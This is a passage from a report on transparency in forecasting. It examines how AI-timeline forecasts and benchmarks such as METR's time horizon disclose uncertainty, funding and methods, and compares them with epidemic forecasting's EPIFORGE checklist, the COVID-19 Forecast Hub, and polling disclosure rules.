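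A test criterion that looked demanding when Metaculus wrote the question may also be a poor measure of general ability now. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020, against roughly 90% for human experts, and that GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023. They also cite researchers who hid one of the answer options and found that GPT-4 guessed it correctly 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training.

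Even careful authors leave out the resolution criteria. Grace and colleagues compare their results with the Metaculus median, which they give as 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, but they do not say what has to happen for the question to resolve. A reader who sees 2031 beside the AI researchers' 2047 might conclude that the Metaculus crowd is 16 years more optimistic. Part of that gap probably comes from the targets, since passing exams and assembling a model car is a lower bar than outperforming people at everything for less money. Readers also cannot tell who is in the crowd, because forecasters may use pseudonyms and the median doesn't show what they know or where they work.

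### METR's time horizon and the people who quote it

METR gives a 95% interval with its time horizon estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, it estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, or 3.5 doublings. At METR's faster growth rate, with a doubling every 130.8 days, a forecaster who started from the top would predict any later milestone 15 months earlier than one who started from the bottom. A trend line through many models is steadier, but forecasters often extrapolate from the newest model alone and give only its central estimate.

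The intervals are so wide partly because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best systems. In January 2026 it released version 1.1 of the test, which enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take people more than eight hours. That month it also published a note, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, to correct common misreadings. A time horizon counts human working time, so a horizon of five hours doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for five hours. The AI usually finishes much sooner. The tasks are also mostly software work, so the figure doesn't carry over to other jobs.

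Costa measured how the change of version affected the scale by plotting seven AI systems' new scores against their old ones, on axes where each step is a doubling. If the new version had raised or lowered every score by the same proportion, the slope would be 1. It was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling on the old test corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. If AI's time horizon had been doubling every six months on the old test, it would appear to double every five months on the new one, even with the same systems. Seven systems are too few to settle the size of the effect, and Costa calculates that it would take about 31 to detect a slope 10% away from 1. But anyone who joins old and new scores into one curve should say so.

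In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, who are among the heaviest users of the time-horizon series, say it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer evidence about how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies, which is closer to what they want to forecast but much harder to check. Their November forecast depends on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI causes "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the pace in AI 2027. Readers can repeat that arithmetic and question the 80%, but they cannot check METR's estimate of the speedup, which came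 from Anthropic's internal data.

### An audit of the public record

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but audited the evidence instead, because the public data could not support a forecast. The audit covers 62 AI systems and everything Costa could record about them up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 27 are closed, meaning that only their developers hold the model, and 35 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it. Costa logged 144 events, such as releases, test results and corrections, each with its date and source.

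Compute-based forecasts predict how much more capable AI becomes with more training, so they need both figures for the same systems. Only 7 of the 62 have both a published estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon:

| | Systems | With a training compute estimate | With a METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 |

Almost all of the 27 closed systems in the sample, which include most of the strongest systems, have a time horizon, but 19 have no compute figure, including every one from 2026. The open-weight systems all have compute figures, but none has a time horizon. These gaps are worse for forecasters than random ones. Developers who withhold their compute differ from those who publish it, so forecasters cannot fill in the missing figures from the published ones. A curve through the seven closed systems with both figures would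 also not show whether compute, better algorithms or better data had caused the improvement.

The evidence is also concentrated. METR's time horizon programme accounts for 52 of the 71 events (73%) that report a quantitative result. Costa does not blame METR, whose documentation made the audit possible. But one programme's errors affect all its results, so the 52 measurements are not independent confirmations. Without a second long-running programme for comparison, nobody can estimate how much METR's choice of tasks biases the trend.

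The audit is a preprint by one person. Costa chose the 62 systems because they were historically important or useful for the planned forecast, and lists four known systems that the sample leaves out, so the percentages describe this sample, not AI in general. The 73% also depends on how Costa counts. METR publishes a horizon at 50% success and another at 80% for each of the 26 systems, which appears to be where the 52 comes from. Counting each system once would give 26 of 45, or 58%, which is still a majority from a single source. The finding about closed systems doesn't depend on the counting, and anyone can check it against the data and code Costa published.

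### Who has checked, and who paid

In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues report that a single person or team usually builds each influential forecasting model, and that outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test different assumptions. The criticism of AI 2027 is an exception, and it suggests how much such checks might find in other models. Sarma and colleagues recommend permanent, independent teams to do this work, like those that already test climate and economic models. They also say forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

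Some of the tests that forecasters extrapolate have had undisclosed ties to AI developers. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and the public learned of it only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's high score. This does not prove that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but forecasters who used FrontierMath results before that day could not have known about OpenAI's involvement. In another case, Meta submitted to a public ranking a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation and that differed substantially from the version it released.

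The most sensitive evidence concerns how much AI already speeds up AI research, because forecasts of takeoff depend on it. Sarma and colleagues note that this evidence comes largely from the developers' own researchers, who have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution. The companies hold more reliable records, such as logs of who or what wrote each piece of code. METR's work at Anthropic partly addresses this problem, since an outside group saw the internal data. However, METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions, and readers still had to trust METR's summary.

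Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the primary drafting of their review, while human researchers directed the work and checked the facts. They also describe their sources of income in general terms and say where to find the full list of donors. Readers can then judge whether it matters that the three developers' models wrote much of a review about when those developers will succeed.

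### What forecasters stand to gain

Forecasters' interests can affect a forecast without any lying, because forecasters make dozens of small choices about definitions, curves and starting points, and can make each one honestly while leaning the same way. An employee of a frontier developer may hold shares that rise when investors expect powerful AI soon, and may also see internal results that nobody outside can. The best-informed forecasters are therefore often those with the most to gain. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, in a series of interviews with current and former staff of three leading AI companies, encouraged viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her.

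Funders can have a different bias. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on the dangers of AI, paid for the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey's questions about human extinction and linked the survey to the growing interest in AI risk within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has. Grace replies in the *FAQ* that money for such surveys is easy to find, so the researchers have little reason to please anyone, and that they spent about $100,000 of it paying respondents to reduce bias. Readers can't verify Grace's motives, but the survey's questions and answers are public, so they can test the criticism. Grace reports that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else.

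The evidence behind bets is harder to check. A forecaster who publicly stakes money on a date has a reason to be accurate, which is why many people trust prediction markets. But markets also take bets on when a company will release its next model, and the company's staff may know the date or be able to change it. Their trades can make the price more accurate, but other readers can't tell whether a sudden movement reflects a leak, a rumour or an opinion. If an employee bets on a release and then publishes a forecast about it, readers would want to know about the bet, but a platform's pooled figure doesn't reveal it.

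The more evidence an author discloses, the less a reader needs to know about such interests. titotal writes under a pseudonym, and few readers know who pays titotal's salary, but anyone could run the code and confirm the errors. Outsiders can't check a company's estimate of its own productivity this way, so they have little to go on except who made it and what they stood to gain. The table compares what a reader can check for seven forecasts and measurements, from the most open to the least.

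| Forecast or measurement | Target | Uncertainty | Method and data | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues: 2047 for all tasks, 2116 for all occupations | Both questions in full | Combined distribution and a sample of individual ones | Cleaning rules, anonymised answers, funders | That the 85% who did not reply think alike |
| AI 2027's supporting forecast: superhuman coder, medians from 2028 to 2033 | Detailed definition | 80% intervals | Model and code | The final adjustment by judgement |
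| METR's time horizon series | Task length, success rate, test version | 95% intervals | Changes to the tasks and known limitations | That the tasks resemble real work |
| *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* | Questions in full | Pooled distributions | Pooling method | That panelists understood complicated questions |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | Four criteria | Pooled distribution | Pooled forecasts, without the reasons behind them | Who the forecasters are and what they know |
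| Lifland and colleagues: Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Definition, assuming no deliberate slowdown | METR's range for the speedup | Reasoning from METR's estimate | The internal Anthropic data behind that estimate |
| Nathan Benaich: "AGI 2027" | None | None | None | Everything |

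## How did epidemiology come to have a reporting checklist for forecasts?

Epidemiologists had the same problem with forecasts of the 2016 Zika epidemic, when some researchers published everything a reader needed to check their work and others published almost nothing. They responded with EPIFORGE 2020, a checklist of 19 items that epidemic forecasting papers should report. They had nearly finished it when COVID-19 appeared. During the pandemic, researchers went further and collected forecasts from dozens of teams in one fixed format.

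### What the Zika forecasts left out

Zika is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe birth defects. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency in February 2016, six months before Rio de Janeiro hosted the Olympic Games, and modellers rushed to predict where the virus would spread. *A systematic review and evaluation of Zika virus forecasting and prediction research* (Kobres, Chretien and colleagues, 2019) examined 73 studies that forecast, predicted or simulated some aspect of the epidemic, and recorded how much information each one gave its readers.

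| What the authors provided | Entirely | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data they used | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Their computer code | 29% | 10% | 62% |
| The uncertainty of their predictions | 43% | 18% | 39% |
| Enough detail on methods to repeat the work | 54% | 41% | 6% |

These percentages are approximate. For most studies a single reviewer made the judgements, and some authors who gave no range may have explored uncertainty in another way, such as by running several scenarios. The sample also includes estimates of how contagious the virus was, which, unlike forecasts, cannot be checked against later events. Still, a second reviewer would hardly have changed the finding that 45 of the 73 studies came with no code.

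Many predictions also came too late, since 51% appeared after the epidemic had peaked in the Americas. Preprints (versions made public before peer review) made results available a median of 119 days earlier, but only 30% of authors posted one.

Kobres and colleagues suggested that epidemic modellers needed a reporting checklist like those other medical researchers already had. People who run clinical trials report them using a checklist called CONSORT, which covers things like how they assigned patients to treatments, and many journals ask for the completed checklist with the manuscript. Simon Pollett, an infectious disease researcher at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research and the last author of the Zika review, then led a search for an equivalent in epidemic forecasting.

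In *Identification and evaluation of epidemic prediction and forecasting reporting guidelines*, Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2020) screened 1,777 publications for rules about what to report, excluding guidance on how to build a model. Only two qualified, one on models for medical decisions and the other on studies that trace infections through genetic data. Neither was specific to epidemic forecasts.

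Pollett and colleagues searched with English terms and did not look outside medicine, although epidemic forecasters often borrow ideas from weather forecasting. They may also have overstated the gap slightly. The 2021 paper *Rapid review of COVID-19 epidemic estimation studies for Iran* mentions an earlier proposal for reporting models of influenza pandemics, but its reviewers agreed that no protocol existed for epidemic predictions in general.

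### How 46 experts chose the items

Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, describe how they made the checklist. A steering committee of six registered the project with the EQUATOR Network, which keeps a library of reporting guidelines for health research, and drafted 20 items in two conference calls. The committee then used a Delphi process, in which experts score proposals separately over several rounds before they meet. The committee invited 69 people, and 46 took part, including modellers, health officials who use forecasts, and journal editors.

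In September, October and December 2019 the panelists scored each item by email from 1 (not important) to 10 (very important). They judged the idea behind each item rather than its wording, and could propose new items in the first two rounds. The committee kept any item with an average of 8 or more and dropped any below 5. Items that averaged 5 to 7 went to a meeting in Baltimore in January 2020. These rules don't cover averages between 7 and 8, but presumably the meeting dealt with those items too.

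According to the Center for Health Security's *The EPIFORGE 2020 statement*, an earlier version of the paper, all 46 panelists could attend the meeting but only 20 did, some of them by video. A simple majority decided each item, so if all 20 voted, 11 people could settle a question on which the full panel had been divided. The full panel reviewed the result afterwards.

This method favours items that most experts already accept. The panel rejected several proposals, including a thorough comparison with other published forecasts, a longer summary for non-specialists, and mandatory release of results as a preprint (Center for Health Security, 2023). The preprint rule would have directly addressed the late publication of the Zika studies, but it would have gone beyond reporting standards by telling authors when to publish.

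### What each item prevents

The 19 items fall into five groups.

| Group | What authors should report | What this helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Study and goals | 1. That the study is a forecast or prediction, in the title or abstract | Readers taking a "what if" calculation for a forecast |
| | 2. Its purpose and forecast targets | Deciding afterwards what counts as success |
| | 3. Full methods | Results that nobody can repeat |
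| | 4. Whether the forecast was prospective, in real time or retrospective | Hindsight passing for foresight |
| Data | 5. Where the data came from | Untraceable figures |
| | 6. The data, or why they are missing | Unexplained secrecy |
| | 7. How the authors processed the data | Hidden choices about missing or extreme values |
| Model | 8. The type of model and its assumptions | Conditions that readers don't know about |
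| | 9. The code, or why it is missing | Errors that outsiders can't find |
| Evaluation | 10. How the authors validated the model, and why in that way | Tests on the same data that shaped the model |
| | 11. How they measured accuracy, and why | Choosing the most flattering measure |
| | 12. A comparison with a simple model, where possible | Credit for complexity that adds nothing |
| | 13. How far ahead they forecast, and why | Trust in forecasts beyond their useful range |
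| | 14. Uncertainty | A single number that looks exact |
| Use by others | 15. A short summary in plain language | Misreading by officials and journalists |
| | 16. A time-stamped version number for published results | Unannounced revisions |
| | 17. Weaknesses | Overconfidence in the model |
| | 18. Implications for public health | Forecasts that answer no practical question |
| | 19. Whether the results apply to other populations | Use in places where the model may fail |

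Pollett and colleagues say a forecast target must be observable, such as the number of new cases two weeks from now, the week in which cases peak, or the appearance of at least one case. They say authors should define the target in the introduction and preferably also in the abstract. A forecast that an outbreak will "peak in March" is ambiguous because infections, reported cases and deaths peak at different times. A team that never specified which it meant could claim success if any of the three peaked that month.

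Item 1 makes forecasts easier to find in a search and separates them from projections. In the earlier version, the group declined to define a forecast because it thought a definition might be too specific. The published version distinguishes the two, so a calculation that assumes nobody tries to control the epidemic, for example, counts as a projection. Under item 8, authors who forecast a continuing epidemic must also state and justify what they assume about present and future interventions. The AI Futures Project had not made its comparable assumptions about slowdowns clear to readers.

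A forecast is prospective if the author makes it before the outcome, and retrospective if the author runs the model on an outbreak that is already over. Retrospective tests are useful, but the author may have known the outcome while building the model. If an author published a Zika curve after the peak and it showed the peak in the right month, the model might have been good, or the author might have known the month. Item 4 requires authors to say which kind of test they ran.

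A time stamp would let readers verify that a forecast came before the event, because it records what the author forecast and when. Pollett and colleagues suggest giving each version of the results a permanent identifier, so that readers can see when a forecast changed. But this is the most weakly worded item on the checklist. Authors are only "encouraged" to do it, and only if they publish their results as a data file. If a forecast appears only as a graph in a paper, readers may still have to take the author's word for when it was made.

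The rules on data and code let authors either share the material or explain why they haven't. Pollett and colleagues accept that some have good reasons not to share, such as intellectual property, barriers to sharing data during an outbreak, or a fear that people will run the model without understanding its limits. They called sharing code "optional, but encouraged" in the earlier version and "strongly encouraged" in the published one. A one-sentence explanation is enough, and nobody has to judge whether the reason is good. Even so, 45 of the Zika studies would have needed one, and a journal editor can check for it in seconds.

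Comparing a forecast with a simple model helps readers see whether the added complexity improved accuracy. Suppose a team's forecasts of next week's cases are off by 12% on average. If repeating this week's figure would have been off by 11%, the team's model did worse than that simple method. Pollett and colleagues suggest seasonal averages or a simple extrapolation from the previous week as benchmarks, but acknowledge that a new disease may have no suitable one. Like the backtest protocol on Costa's list, this item goes a little beyond disclosure, though it applies only "where possible".

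Authors must also justify how far ahead they forecast, because epidemic forecasts get worse further into the future. A model that predicts next week's cases well may be useless for next month's, and averaging its accuracy over all weeks would hide this. Pollett and colleagues therefore recommend showing how accuracy and precision change as the forecast reaches further ahead.

Under the checklist, forecasters can express uncertainty as a range around each number, a full set of probabilities, a test of how the result changes with the assumptions, or a description in words. They should present it clearly in the results and ideally mention it again in the abstract. The plain-language summary must explain the uncertainty as well as the forecast, because Pollett and colleagues worry that officials and journalists who misread a forecast will stop trusting forecasters.

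While preparing the checklist, Pollett and colleagues wrote that they were considering items on funding and sponsorship, but none of the final 19 items covers either. This may be because medical journals usually ask authors about funding anyway, though a forecaster who publishes on a website isn't asked.

### One format for every COVID-19 forecast

The Baltimore meeting was held just before the COVID-19 pandemic. Panel members were able to try the checklist on their own forecasts of the new disease, and they made no changes to it as a result. Meanwhile, other scientists complained that governments were relying on models outsiders could not examine. Pollett and colleagues cite a 2020 article in The Lancet arguing in its title that the evidence informing Britain's response "must be transparent".

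In March 2020, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where EPIFORGE co-author Nicholas Reich works, launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Teams sent it forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths for each of the next four weeks, and the Hub kept every submission in a public archive. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) reports that the Hub received forecasts from more than 80 models. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the Hub's data for its forecasting web page.

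The organisers borrowed the idea from the CDC's influenza forecasting contests, as *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (2023) recounts, but changed the format. Entrants in those contests divided their probability among ranges fixed in advance, known as bins. That works for seasonal flu because forecasters know its usual scale. In a new pandemic, one state might have five deaths in a week and another a thousand, and nobody could say in April what the figures would be in December. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) explains that the Hub therefore asked for quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of not exceeding. Each team can then choose numbers to suit the place and the week.

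Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2020 an invented team forecasts weekly COVID-19 deaths in one state. These are five of the quantiles it might submit:

| Week ending Saturday | 2.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 150 | 185 | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| 19 December | 140 | 190 | 210 | 235 | 300 |
| 26 December | 120 | 185 | 220 | 260 | 380 |
| 2 January | 100 | 180 | 230 | 290 | 480 |

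In the first row, the team thinks there is a 25% chance of 185 deaths or fewer and an even chance of 200 or fewer. The outer columns form a 95% interval, whose width grows from 100 deaths to 380 over the four weeks as the team becomes less sure. The real format for deaths had 23 quantiles for each week, from 1% to 99%, so a four-week forecast for one state contained 92 numbers. For cases the Hub asked for seven quantiles. Each submission also needed a point forecast, a single best estimate.

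*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) describes the Hub's checks on forecasts. The Hub rejected negative numbers and quantiles in the wrong order, such as a 25% value higher than the 50% value. A team's forecast for a place counted towards the combined forecast only if it included every quantile for all four weeks, but teams didn't have to cover every place.

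Because all the forecasts had the same form, anyone could score them with the same formula. The score for a single interval is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The penalty is the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval, multiplied by 2/α, where α is the probability the team gave to outcomes outside the interval. The multiplier is 4 for a 50% interval (α = 0.5) and 40 for a 95% interval (α = 0.05).

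If 230 people die in the week ending 12 December, the invented team's 50% interval of 185 to 215 misses by 15. The interval is 30 wide, so it scores 30 + 4 × 15 = 90, and lower scores are better. A rival with an interval of 190 to 240 scores 50. A cautious team that offers 0 to 500 scores 500, so teams gain nothing by being this vague. A simple baseline of 170 to 240 would score 70 and beat the invented team, even though it doesn't model how diseases spread. The Hub included a baseline model, so researchers could make this comparison for every team.

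The common format also let the organisers combine the forecasts, quantile by quantile. *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2020) describes an early combined forecast that took a simple average of the teams' numbers. Later the Hub used the median, which is less sensitive to mistakes. If three teams give 200, 240 and 310 deaths for the same quantile, the average is 250 and the median is 240. If the third team types 3,100 by accident, the average rises to 1,180 but the median is still 240.

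The number of models in the combined forecast grew from fewer than ten in April 2020 to 49 in December. *A spatiotemporal machine learning approach to forecasting COVID-19 incidence* (2021) reports that the combined forecast was more accurate on average than every individual model at all four forecast horizons. Some team usually did better on any one prediction, and the combined forecast was less accurate four weeks ahead than one week ahead.

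The archive has remained useful. In *Chimeric forecasting*, researchers put questions modelled on the Hub's targets to forecasters on Metaculus and a similar platform, to combine human judgement with the models. In October 2026, *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* used 127 weeks of the Hub's hospital forecasts, from 18 individual models and two combined ones, to illustrate a new statistical method. The Hub's forecasters did not have to do anything more, because they had already stated the target, the date, the uncertainty and how far ahead they were forecasting in a machine-readable form.

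A hub enforces several EPIFORGE items without relying on authors to be diligent. A team that omitted its uncertainty was left out of that week's combined forecast, whereas an author who ignores a checklist may face no consequence. The public archive also showed whether a forecast was prospective. The Hub published information about teams' methods, but the numbers alone don't reveal a model's code, data or assumptions about lockdowns. This kind of scoring also depends on regular outcomes, which weekly death counts provided and AI milestones do not.

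### How researchers have used EPIFORGE since 2021

Pollett and colleagues published the EPIFORGE checklist in October 2021, 21 months after the Baltimore meeting, and encouraged modelling groups to endorse it and journals to adopt it. By then, journals had printed many COVID-19 forecasts without it. The EQUATOR Network soon listed it in its library as *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (2021), but the library already held more than 440 guidelines, and listing a guideline there doesn't oblige anyone to use it. No journal appears to require EPIFORGE by name.

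EPIFORGE's main users so far seem to be reviewers grading other people's studies. In *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, Lim, Jafari and colleagues (2023) turned it into nine criteria, each worth up to two points, and scored 176 studies that mapped the risk of dengue, Zika and similar diseases. The median score was 13 out of 18. Many authors did not discuss whether their models would work elsewhere, and the weakest papers were often unclear about their aims, setting or data sources. Three of the reviewers, including the senior author, had helped to write EPIFORGE, so this adoption was not fully independent.

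Lim and colleagues rated 117 of 176 studies "high" or "very high" for reporting. Across all 176, 86 had tested their predictions on data kept out of the model, so at least 31 of the well-reported studies had not. A checklist can make this omission visible but can't correct it. The scores also can't show whether EPIFORGE improved anything, because the studies date from 2002 to 2022 and most came out before it existed.

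Reviewers have also used the checklist to judge the quality of forecasts, which is not its purpose. *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease* (Qi, Nobel and colleagues, 2026) judged 19 forecasting studies on four criteria based on EPIFORGE: whether the data were complete, whether the model handled seasons and changing conditions, whether it was tested on later data, and whether the measures of accuracy were suitable. These criteria mostly assess how well the studies forecast, whereas EPIFORGE covers whether a study describes its tests and explains its choice of measures. Only three of the 19 studies tested forecasts on later, unseen data, which is a poor result for the field but little evidence of whether the studies followed the checklist.

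Some reviewers don't use the checklist by Pollett and colleagues. *Respiratory viral infections*, a 2025 review that included 75 forecasting studies, mostly of COVID-19, assessed quality with a general-purpose checklist for medical research. One review is weak evidence of neglect, but Pollett and colleagues wrote their checklist for this kind of study.

Nobody appears to have checked a sample of epidemic forecasts against all 19 items. Such an audit is feasible, since researchers have done one for a related checklist on COVID-19 antibody surveys. *Adherence of SARS‐CoV‐2 Seroepidemiologic Studies to the ROSES‐S Reporting Guideline* (2024) found that the median of 199 surveys reported 48% of that checklist's items.

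## What do polling, intelligence, climate science, official economics and equity research require, and why did they start?

Epidemiologists wrote EPIFORGE after the Zika forecasts disappointed them. Rules in five other fields also seem to have followed public failures, although in polling, intelligence and climate science somebody had already written or proposed the rule before the failure. The failures involved the 1948 election for pollsters, Iraq's missing weapons for American intelligence agencies, a false claim about glaciers for climate scientists, the inflation of 2022 for British economists, and the crash in internet shares for Wall Street analysts.

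### American pollsters

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) is the main professional body for people who run surveys in the United States. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), anyone who releases survey results should state 12 things at the same time:

1. how they collected the data;
2. who paid for the research and who carried it out;
3. the exact questions, with any instructions or context that might have influenced the answers;
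4. the population they studied;
5. how they found and recruited people, and whether they paid them;
6. how they conducted the interviews, and in which languages;
7. the dates;
8. the number of people interviewed, and how precise the results are;
9. how they weighted the answers (counted some people more heavily so that the sample resembles the population);
10. how they processed the data and checked its quality;
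11. the limitations of the research;
12. what they used AI for, and how people checked its work.

Researchers have to disclose other information only if someone asks for it, and then within 30 days. This includes the figures needed to calculate a response rate, and enough detail about any statistical model for others to repeat the analysis. Researchers should also share the data within a year or explain why they can't. If a supplier withholds a detail about the sample, the researcher has to say that it is missing.

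A pollster who interviews a random sample must give the margin of error. A pollster who recruits volunteers online may give a measure of precision only with a detailed account of the model behind it, and otherwise must state that there is none. In June 2026 AAPOR's members decided that researchers shouldn't use the words "poll" and "survey" for answers that AI has generated.

AAPOR applies the code to everyone who does this kind of research, members or not. If someone complains, a committee investigates, and the most severe penalty it has used against non-members is public censure. Members may say they follow the code but may not cite this as evidence of competence, because AAPOR doesn't certify competence.

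The debate that led to the code began before November 1948, when the three best-known pollsters, George Gallup, Elmo Roper and Archibald Crossley, all wrongly predicted that President Harry Truman would lose. Smith (1999), in *Developing Nonresponse Standards*, recounts that pollsters appointed a standards committee in 1946, at the conference that led to AAPOR's foundation. A year later, a plan to give the new association a Standards Board nearly broke it up. Commercial pollsters feared that a board would impose burdensome requirements, and one called it "authoritarian". Part of the quarrel was about sampling. Academics and government statisticians favoured random samples, while most commercial firms told their interviewers to find set numbers of each type of person. The members kept the plan but renamed the board a committee because that sounded milder.

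At its 1948 conference AAPOR "commended", but did not adopt, a list of about 15 facts that every survey report should include. Leaders of the commercial firms had written it. Bower (1949), in *Proceedings of the American Association for Public Opinion Research*, records that the June 1949 meeting was the first full gathering since the pollsters' "November setback". The 1948 conference therefore came before the election, and the first disclosure list can't have been a response to the polls' failure to predict Truman's win.

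The 1948 polling failure didn't produce a binding rule either. AAPOR's president told the 1949 meeting that "our standards must be self-imposed" and suggested a review board, and the association endorsed an outside investigation of the election polls. A year later the chair of the standards committee decided not to press for rules about good and bad research, because earlier committees had failed to agree on any. The code that members adopted in 1960 asked them to describe their methods "in appropriate detail" but didn't list the details. AAPOR's council endorsed a list as desirable practice in 1967, and members made it compulsory in 1986.

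Politicians may have sped this up in the 1960s. In June 1968, according to Time's *Polls*, the major pollsters formed a committee to publicise standards for their work. The next month Gallup had Richard Nixon beating Hubert Humphrey by two points, and a week later Louis Harris had Humphrey ahead by five. Gallup's son admitted to "a credibility-gap problem", and the two firms issued a joint statement that attributed the difference to timing and shifting opinion. The Harvard Crimson's *Poll Power* (1968) reported that one congressman, alarmed that rivals were collaborating, wanted a House committee on polls. Another, Lucien Nedzi, proposed a "Truth-in-Polling" bill, which Congress never passed. It would have required pollsters to file a political poll's sponsor, sampling details, questions, dates, interview method and results with the Library of Congress within 72 hours of publication.

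The threat of a law gave pollsters a reason to regulate themselves, but it is uncertain how much it influenced them. Their committee predated the quarrel between Gallup and Harris, and AAPOR's list predated the committee. It is unclear whether Nedzi's bill came before the committee.

Pollsters didn't always follow compulsory disclosure rules. The 1986 rules covered completion rates, which measure how many of the people approached took part. In 1998 the columnist Arianna Huffington asked polling organisations for the response rate of their latest national poll, and reported that none of the six she named had supplied it. Smith points out that she left out at least one organisation that had supplied its rate. Some AAPOR members saw no use in answering someone who campaigned against polls. Others replied that the rule entitled anyone to the information, and the chair of the standards committee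 concluded that disclosure mattered "no matter what the motivations of the questioner". AAPOR set up a disclosure committee the following year.

Enforcement has been slow and the penalties light. In 1994 the Republican Party campaigned on a list of promises called the Contract with America, and said that at least 60% of the public supported each one. Its pollster, Frank Luntz, refused to give basic facts about the research, calling them proprietary. *A Meeting Place and More…* (Smith, ed., 2022), a history of AAPOR, recounts that the association spent 14 months on the case and censured Luntz in April 1997, more than two years after the election. Luntz later said he had "made money off that incident", because some business clients liked a pollster who kept secrets.

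After polls wrongly showed Barack Obama comfortably ahead in New Hampshire's 2008 primary, AAPOR asked 21 polling firms how they had conducted their surveys in that and other primaries. It censured one, Strategic Vision, for refusing to disclose its response rates and weighting methods, but stressed that it had not judged the quality or accuracy of the firm's polls. Days later the website FiveThirtyEight published a statistical analysis suggesting, but not proving, that some of the firm's results might be fraudulent. The disclosure rule couldn't establish whether Strategic Vision had invented its data, but the firm's refusal gave readers a reason to distrust its figures.

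In 2014, AAPOR launched a Transparency Initiative that recognises organisations that agree to disclose their methods and show that they can. It grew out of a dispute AAPOR couldn't settle over whether a survey of online volunteers could be scientific. Members who disagreed about that could still agree that pollsters should say how they found the volunteers. Nearly 90 organisations had joined by about 2020.

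### British pollsters

The British Polling Council is an association of polling firms whose rules bind only its members. Its *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires every published report of a poll to give the client, the dates, the interview method, the population covered, the percentages behind the conclusions, and the size and geographical coverage of the sample. Within two working days the firm must also publish its full tables and its sampling and weighting methods, or supply them on request. The tables must show every question in the order asked.

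Under the council's rule on leaks and selective quotation, a client may keep a private poll secret, but if it publishes one result, the polling firm must release any other findings that bear on the same topic or cast doubt on the published one. In 2021 a minister quoted one finding from a government survey, and somebody asked for the related questions. The department released them after the council's president wrote to explain the rule.

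Pollsters must also point out any change in method since their previous poll of the same election. When a party rises three points, it may have gained support, or the firm may have changed how it treats undecided voters. AI forecasters face the same problem when a test's version changes between two measurements.

The council requires every poll of voting intentions to carry the same statement of uncertainty. Based on polls at recent general elections, it gives a 9 in 10 chance that a party's true support is within four points of the estimate, and a 2 in 3 chance that it is within two. The textbook margin of error, which covers only random sampling, is about 2.5 points at the 90% level for a party at 40% in a random sample of 1,000 people. The council's figure is more than one and a half times as large because it is based on how wrong past polls were, whatever the cause. However, pollsters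 have to print the same statement on a poll taken years before an election, when nobody can observe the true value.

The council's launch notice, British Polling Council (2004), mentions a parliamentary motion, signed by more than 80 MPs, that regretted "the decline of self-regulation" among pollsters. The MPs complained of unscientific polls, techniques designed to produce the result a client wanted, and secrecy about methods. They didn't mention any failed prediction, and the polls' worst recent failure, in 1992, was 12 years earlier, so the council's origin has little to do with a missed election. The eight founding firms modelled the council on the American pollsters' council, which had grown out of the 1968 committee.

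A polling failure did change the rules later. In 2015 the final polls had the Conservatives and Labour about level, and the Conservatives won by nearly seven points. The British Polling Council and the Market Research Society, the industry's professional body, commissioned an inquiry, which blamed unrepresentative samples. Its recommendations included that firms flag changes in their methods. LSE's *Improving election polling methodologies* credits the inquiry with changes to both bodies' rules. The council introduced the uncertainty statement in 2018, after analysing the record of past polls.

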